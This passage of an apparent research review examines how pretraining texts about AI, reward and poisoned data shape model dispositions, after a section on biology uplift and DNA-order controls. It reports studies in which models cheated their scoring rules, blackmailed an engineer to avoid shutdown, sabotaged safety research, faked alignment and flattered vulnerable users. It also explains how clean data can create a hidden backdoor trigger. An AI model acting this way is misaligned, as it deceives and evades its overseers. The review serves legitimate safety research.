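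People with AI did get further. For 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked, the share who reached the stage was higher with AI than without it. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Those with AI also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

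The models often gave wrong answers on one task requiring detailed analysis of DNA, and novices could not easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because watching someone's hands teaches more than reading instructions. Filtering pretraining data addresses neither problem, and it can remove only the help a model gives, which in this trial was small or too uncertain to measure.

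The result is weaker evidence about newer models in automated laboratories. GPT-5 came out during the trial, and participants could use it for the last two weeks. The same model later improved on the best published recipe at Ginkgo. The tasks were very different, but so was the support the model had. Beginners did the lab work in the trial, while Ginkgo used robots that professionals had programmed and kept running.

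Models have also improved. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a June 2026 model scored higher on three of the group's four biology knowledge tests than any earlier model SecureBio had tested. This improvement should reduce the errors that misled novices, but not their difficulties with pipettes. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate what happens when people add tools that automate laboratory work. They also provided the materials and the laboratory, which an outsider would have to obtain.

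A better test of filtering would give a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered model the same robots and the same harmless goal, then count how many rounds of experiments the filtered model needs to catch up. This would measure relearning in experiments instead of tokens. The comparison would start with a round designed from memory, like GPT-5's first round at Ginkgo.

### Controls on materials and access

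An agent that learns by experiment needs physical materials and equipment, and suppliers can refuse to provide them regardless of what the agent knows. Such controls work equally well on models trained on filtered or unfiltered data and on open-weight models that someone has retrained.

Screening DNA orders is the most developed safeguard. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each sequence with those of regulated organisms and toxins, check who the customer is, and pass doubtful orders to an expert. The comparison can only catch sequences that resemble known ones. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a warning from researchers at several universities that AI models can already design sequences that screening software would miss. That makes the check on the customer more important.

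Screening of gene synthesis orders has been largely voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have followed a shared screening protocol since 2009. In 2024 the US government told buyers with federal funding to order only from suppliers that screen, but an executive order in May 2025 directed officials to revise or replace that framework. Britain published voluntary guidance for suppliers in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would make screening mandatory in the European Union.

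A laboratory that customers operate remotely is another natural place for safety checks, because its staff can see both the customer and the whole experiment. They can verify who is requesting the work and on whose behalf, refuse certain organisms or materials, and require a person's approval before a new kind of work begins. Each company seems to set most of these checks itself, although general laws on biosafety, dangerous materials and exports still apply. A checking program like Ginkgo's could enforce some of the checks with little extra work, since every design already passes through it.

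Automated laboratories are also easier to audit than ordinary ones. Ginkgo's system recorded ingredient batches, dispensing errors, instrument settings and each plate's actual incubation time, and GPT-5 wrote notes on its reasoning. An investigator could compare what the agent said it was testing with what the robots did. But no general rule seems to require laboratories to keep such logs for outside inspection.

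AI companies can make similar checks on their own customers. Bettelheim and Owens report that Anthropic disrupted five possible cases of its models supporting biological weapons development between December 2025 and August 2026. The company concluded that it needs signals about who its users are and must retain some data to detect misuse. It also said that state actors of concern "routinely evade our access controls". A state can run its own laboratory and make its own materials, so controls on suppliers constrain it much less than they do a lone novice.

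Bettelheim and Owens describe a patchwork of US laws and agencies that oversee risky research, and voluntary consultations between AI companies and federal officials. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wants the government to review the most powerful models for national security risks. A review before release would cover what a model can do at that point. Rules for DNA suppliers and remote laboratories would still apply after the model starts learning from its own experiments.

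## Training texts about AI, and behaviour later shaped by reward

Checks on DNA orders and laboratory customers limit what an agent can obtain, regardless of its knowledge. Whether the agent would attempt something harmful depends on its dispositions. Developers shape these mostly in post-training, but several research groups have also tried to shape them earlier, by choosing which texts about AI to include in the training data.

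### How a model could learn its part from texts

A language model's training corpus contains many texts about AI, including science fiction in which machines deceive their makers and technical papers on how an AI might hide its goals. When a prompt tells the model that it is an AI assistant, it may draw on what those texts say about how AIs behave. If most of them show AIs behaving badly, the model may behave badly too. Researchers call this hypothesis self-fulfilling misalignment. It assumes that a model can apply what its training texts state even when the prompt doesn't repeat it, as GPT-3.5 did when it identified Paris from distances scattered across its training texts.

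Some evidence for the hypothesis comes from Anthropic. In a fictional test of whether a model would sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the model treats such a prompt as the start of a dramatic story. It then leaves the character it learned in safety training, the paper suggests, and acts the way pretraining taught it to expect an AI to act.

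A developer could respond by removing the texts that show AIs behaving badly or by adding texts that show them behaving well.

### Four models with different reading about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested both options in *Alignment Pretraining*. They compared text models with 6.9 billion weights, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the material about AI. The baseline was a model from *Deep Ignorance* trained on ordinary web text. For a filtered model, they used a keyword list to remove general discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of intelligent machines, such as HAL 9000 from the film *2001*. The list flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the mid-training data.

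Two more models were trained on the unfiltered corpus plus about 1% extra documents, which other language models wrote for the experiment as news articles, research papers, lecture transcripts and film plots. One set of documents shows an AI taking the harmful course in a high-stakes situation, and the other shows it considering that course and deciding against it.

The test has 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two actions. In one question, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal to the developer's specification or secretly loyal to the model's own values. Tice and colleagues produced documents for 2,671 of the questions, about 2,800 of each kind per question. They based the other 1,503 questions on a textbook and produced no documents for them. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

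| Model | Questions with matching documents | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% |
| AI texts filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the baseline's 45% shows only a weak preference. Adding good examples created a strong preference, which carried over to the textbook questions. Filtering helped much less. Tice and colleagues think this is because the filtered training data contained very few examples of an AI facing such a choice, whereas the added documents showed an AI considering the bad option and rejecting it. The result also makes the developer's job easier, since writing an extra 1% of text takes less effort than finding every story about a harmful AI.

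All four models then went through the same post-training, in which they imitated 2.15 million example conversations and learned from 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model with good examples 9%, so most of the difference remained. The model that had read about misbehaving AIs ended up less misaligned than the baseline, which the simple form of the hypothesis does not predict. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour is easier to train away from it. If so, a thorough filter could make later training less effective.

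The good examples can also be added late. When about 500 million tokens of them were added in a short extra stage at the end of pretraining, 15.2% of answers were misaligned after post-training, compared with 13.2% when the examples were included throughout. A developer can therefore apply the method to a model it has already pretrained. Models with added good examples scored two to four points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

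This evidence is limited. The test, a choice between two written options, measures a model's answers about what an AI would do, and these models were too weak to act as agents. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model per corpus, and their post-training used no reinforcement learning, the stage most likely to change an agent's behaviour.

### What reinforcement learning on other subjects leaves behind

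OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports testing the same documents on a stronger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another on the same amount about misbehaving ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

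On the questions from Tice and colleagues, the three models came out in the expected order, but with smaller gaps and much higher scores overall. The harm from the bad documents mostly disappeared as reinforcement learning went on. In realistic conversations, the two models with extra documents scored about the same, and at least as well as the third. On agent tasks, such as coding problems that a model can pass only by cheating, the models' averages did not differ significantly. The study therefore replicates the original finding on questions close to the documents' subject, but finds little of the effect elsewhere.

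Good and bad documents often had the same effect, so the OpenAI team suspect that training on any text about alignment makes the subject easier for a model to recognise. They also mention a less welcome possibility, that the documents teach a model to notice when someone is testing it.

Anthropic had more success when Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, the company's statement of the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AIs acting admirably. They tested it in a fictional scenario where an AI about to be shut down could blackmail an engineer. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of these texts were aimed at the scenario. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar experiment on Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

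Anthropic also found that training on an assistant's reasons for behaving well had more effect than training on examples of the behaviour alone. When it trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resists a similar temptation, misaligned choices fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the transcripts also explained its values, they fell to about 3%.

These improvements lasted through reinforcement learning, unlike the effects OpenAI measured. The two companies used different documents and rewarded different things. Anthropic's reinforcement learning in this experiment targeted harmlessness, so it pushed the model in the same direction as the documents, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers, whatever the model's character. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage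 cheating.

### Why a rewarded shortcut needs no text

Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring rule instead of doing the task as intended. For example, if a program exits before its tests run, a poorly designed scoring rule may count the absence of failures as a pass.

A common form of reinforcement learning has the model attempt the same task several times and then changes the weights θ as follows:

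change in θ ∝ Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄) · ∇ log π(τᵢ)

Rᵢ is the score of attempt τᵢ, R̄ is the group's average score, and π(τᵢ) is the model's probability of producing that attempt. The gradient ∇ log π(τᵢ) is the direction in which to move the weights to make the attempt more likely. Suppose nine honest attempts at a faulty problem score 0 and a tenth exits early and scores 1, so the average is 0.1. Training then makes the early exit more likely, with a strength of 0.9, and each honest attempt less likely, with a strength of 0.1. The model cheats slightly more often on the next task, so more groups contain a cheating attempt and training reinforces cheating further.

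Nothing in the formula refers to a text. The shortcut only has to occur once, by accident or because the model reasoned its way to it. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of containing it, the chance that it turns up at least once in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

Filtering out every description of the trick might lower the 0.5% and delay the discovery, but any model that can program knows that programs can exit, so it could still find the trick. AlphaGo Zero similarly found standard Go openings without training on human games.

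The same process can teach a model to mistreat people. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens trained 11 open-weight models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on scores from simulated users. Half of the users wanted approval, such as an aspiring fashion model who hoped to hear that smoking was a good way to stay thin. The other half responded well to sound advice. Some models learned to encourage the users who wanted approval while giving the others sensible advice, even though the training contained no examples of flattery to imitate.

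Larger models exploited users less when the prompt cast the model as a life coach (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more when it cast the model as a general assistant (+0.81). Most standard safety tests run before training did not predict which models would misbehave.

Earlier training still matters, because a model can only receive a reward for something it does. Eshuijs and colleagues found that this partly protects a model that rarely produces harmful answers, but that training on answers the model did not produce itself bypasses the protection. Texts about AI could therefore make bad behaviour less likely to start, but they do not stop reward from strengthening it once it has started.

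### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

The main worry about models that cheat on programming tests is that cheating may change how they behave elsewhere. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), using programming environments that a model could cheat. According to the summary in Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that had learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims, none of which had been rewarded.

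Ordinary safety training on conversations only partly helped. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the Anthropic models behaved well in chat-like tests after this training but stayed misaligned as agents, so a developer who tested only conversations would have missed the problem.

Researchers call this spread from a narrow habit to general bad behaviour "emergent misalignment". *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) found that general misalignment is easier for a model to learn than misbehaviour confined to the narrow case, and more stable. General misalignment also has more influence on the model's predictions of ordinary pretraining text, which suggests that pretraining predisposes models to learn it.

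A toy calculation shows how this could work. Suppose that pretraining has left a model able to play two characters, a conscientious AI with a weight of 95% and an unscrupulous one with 5%. The conscientious one cheats on 1% of tasks and the unscrupulous one on 50%. After seeing that the model cheated, the probability that it was playing the unscrupulous character is

(0.05 × 0.5) / (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 72%

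If training strengthens whatever produced the cheating, it mostly strengthens the unscrupulous character, which then appears in other tasks too. If the instructions instead allow cheating in this exercise, and both characters therefore cheat 90% of the time, the same calculation gives a 5% probability that the unscrupulous character produced the cheating. Cheating is then no longer evidence of character. The numbers are invented, and training does not literally apply this formula.

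The second case is inoculation prompting, the remedy that worked best for MacDiarmid and colleagues. During training, the developer adds a line to the task instructions saying that cheating is acceptable here. The model still learns to cheat, but it does not become misaligned in other ways. The developer can leave the line out after deployment.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion weights. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests that an honest solution would fail, and the instructions hinted at the available cheats. Their misalignment score averaged ten measures. In one scenario the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, and in another it could frame a colleague. Models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36 across runs. With the inoculating line, cheating models scored about the same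 as models that had never learned to cheat.

A team at the UK AI Security Institute that also tried to replicate the Anthropic study found no measurable benefit from the remedy in the models it tested, according to Jose and Stastny. Eshuijs and colleagues point out that the MacDiarmid study used closed models and published few training details, so outsiders cannot easily tell why results differ.

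Reward can improve dispositions as well. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour well beyond the subjects used in training, and that the gains held up under adversarial pressure. The result depends on which behaviour the scoring rule rewards, so designing practice environments is a form of data curation, as it was for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

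### Documents and reward in the same model

Few studies vary both the texts about AI and the reinforcement learning that follows, and those few train an already pretrained model on added documents. Tice and colleagues varied the pretraining corpus itself but ran no reinforcement learning. No published study seems to have pretrained models from scratch on different accounts of AI and then rewarded them for cheating.

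The earliest of the partial tests is *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, published by Anthropic in January 2025. Hu, Wright and colleagues wrote two sets of documents about a fictional Claude, one in which it always cheats its scoring rule when it can and one in which it never does. The documents discuss cheating but contain no examples of it. In one test, the largest model cheated on 4.7% of tasks before training on the documents, 9.1% after training on the first set, and 3.5% after training on the second.

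More realistic post-training removed the most harmful effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests that grade a program, and left small differences in milder behaviour. The team then trained some models with reinforcement learning on a simple task that accepted both honest and cheating solutions. Before this training, all the models reasoned very little about how to maximise reward. During it, they all began to cheat more, but those trained on documents about a cheating Claude reasoned about reward much more often than the rest. The documents had left a tendency that ordinary tests did not reveal but later rewards brought out.

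Jose and Stastny tried to use documents to protect a model from wider misalignment in later training that the developer does not control. They reasoned that if telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable prevents such misalignment, teaching it the same idea beforehand might too. They trained Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, explaining that reward hacking helps developers find and fix flaws. Afterwards, the model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and approved of its own cheating.

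The protection failed, and after reinforcement learning the document-trained models scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, higher than every run without the documents. They also learned to cheat sooner, nearly always within 10 to 15 of the 24 training steps, probably because the documents both described the cheats and praised them. Even before reinforcement learning, the documents had made the model somewhat more willing to disrupt a monitoring system. Adding a permissive instruction during training still helped these models, although one wording worked unreliably.

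The failure conflicts with another account of the earlier Anthropic study, in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, which says that MacDiarmid and colleagues eliminated the misalignment with documents that cut the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour. Jose and Stastny used one model, one environment and one style of document, so a better or larger set of documents might work. But Tice and colleagues also tried adding documents to counter emergent misalignment and found no benefit.

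Documents had more effect when they did not have to overcome a model's existing belief. In a second experiment, Jose and Stastny trained the model on texts saying that AIs that cheat also tend to judge actions by their consequences. Learning to cheat did not normally change a model's ethical views, but after training on these texts, it made the model's answers to moral questions significantly more consequentialist. Similarly, in *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand. In these experiments, the later training determined which behaviour the model learned, and the documents influenced what else changed with it. Documents could not undo the link between cheating and bad character, perhaps because the model had absorbed that link from vastly more text.

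*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) measured how little contrary training it takes to cancel the documents' effect. Its models choose which ship to send on a trading run. One group read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow an ethical charter, and another read about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both groups then trained on 8,192 worked examples in which the two motives lead to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the charter models followed the charter 90% of the time and the profit models chose profit 92% of the time, so the documents had determined how each model interpreted the same examples.

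The team then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that clearly favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the charter models followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the profit models chose profit 46% of the time. The charter models still discussed and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

Reinforcement learning weakened the documents' effect even when the reward favoured neither motive. In a model with 26 billion weights, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34% after training on examples, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the profitable ship.

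The charter was fictional, so nothing in the model's earlier training data supported it. A real disposition such as honesty has far more supporting text and might be harder to override. But when documents and later training have conflicted, the model's behaviour has usually followed the later training, which used much less data. An agent that learns from users' approval or completed tasks keeps receiving such training for as long as it operates, whereas it trained on texts about AI only once. Asking the agent about its views would not reveal the change, since the models in both studies kept expressing the view their documents had taught them.

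### Data that looks harmless

If later data have this much influence, a developer would want to screen them. Dispositions are harder to screen for than biology content, because a text can teach a habit without mentioning it.

Some training data carries a disposition that no reader could find. In research on subliminal learning, Anthropic and several partners had an owl-preferring model write sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misalignment can spread the same way. The effect occurs only if both models descend from the same base model, a condition a company meets whenever it fine-tunes each version of its agent on the previous version's logs.

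*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that the danger of a batch of data can also depend on what else is in the training set. The researchers told a copy of Qwen3, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in response to a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy trained on them never answered in German, even after ten epochs. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that an ordinary copy had written for other users. A model trained on the combined set answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English, so adding the clean data had created a hidden trigger, or backdoor.

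Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. In the first lists, two things always occur together, the number task and the name Michael, so the model cannot tell which of them goes with German. It attributes German mostly to the task, because that takes a smaller change, and the habit does not show in normal conversation, which contains no number task. The clean lists contain the same task without the habit. That rules out the task and leaves the name. The expected strength of the backdoor, from 0 to 1, is

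L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c the number of clean ones, and q how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists attributing the behaviour to the task and the name. With the team's illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500), 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L ≈ 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean ones raises L to 76%. If the clean examples have nothing in common with the poisoned ones, L stays at 3%.

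A harmful version of the experiment produced a weaker effect. The poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on low-stakes tasks under an instruction that asked it to cheat, as in inoculation prompting. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time when it saw that instruction again, compared with 4.3% before training. When the cheating examples made up 20% of the data and the rest were ordinary answers to similar tasks, the rate rose to 15.7% with the instruction but stayed at 4.5% under a normal prompt. Inoculation prompting may therefore leave some misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the one from training.

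These experiments used small models and mostly a light form of fine-tuning. Clarke and colleagues have not tested pretraining. With enough poisoned examples, one model learned the habit without any clean data, which their formula does not explain. They also mixed the poisoned and clean data together, so it is unknown whether the same thing happens when a model receives them months apart, as an agent under continued training would.

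Still, the finding undermines the natural approach of checking each batch of an agent's new data separately and training on those that pass. Training on only the poisoned lists, or only the clean ones, would have revealed nothing. A developer would have to train a trial copy on the old and new data together and test how it behaves, which takes far more compute than running a classifier. The test would also have to include the right cue, and real logs contain many possible cues, such as a customer's name or a company's standard template. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising features that identify where data came from before mixing them, but they have not yet tested this.
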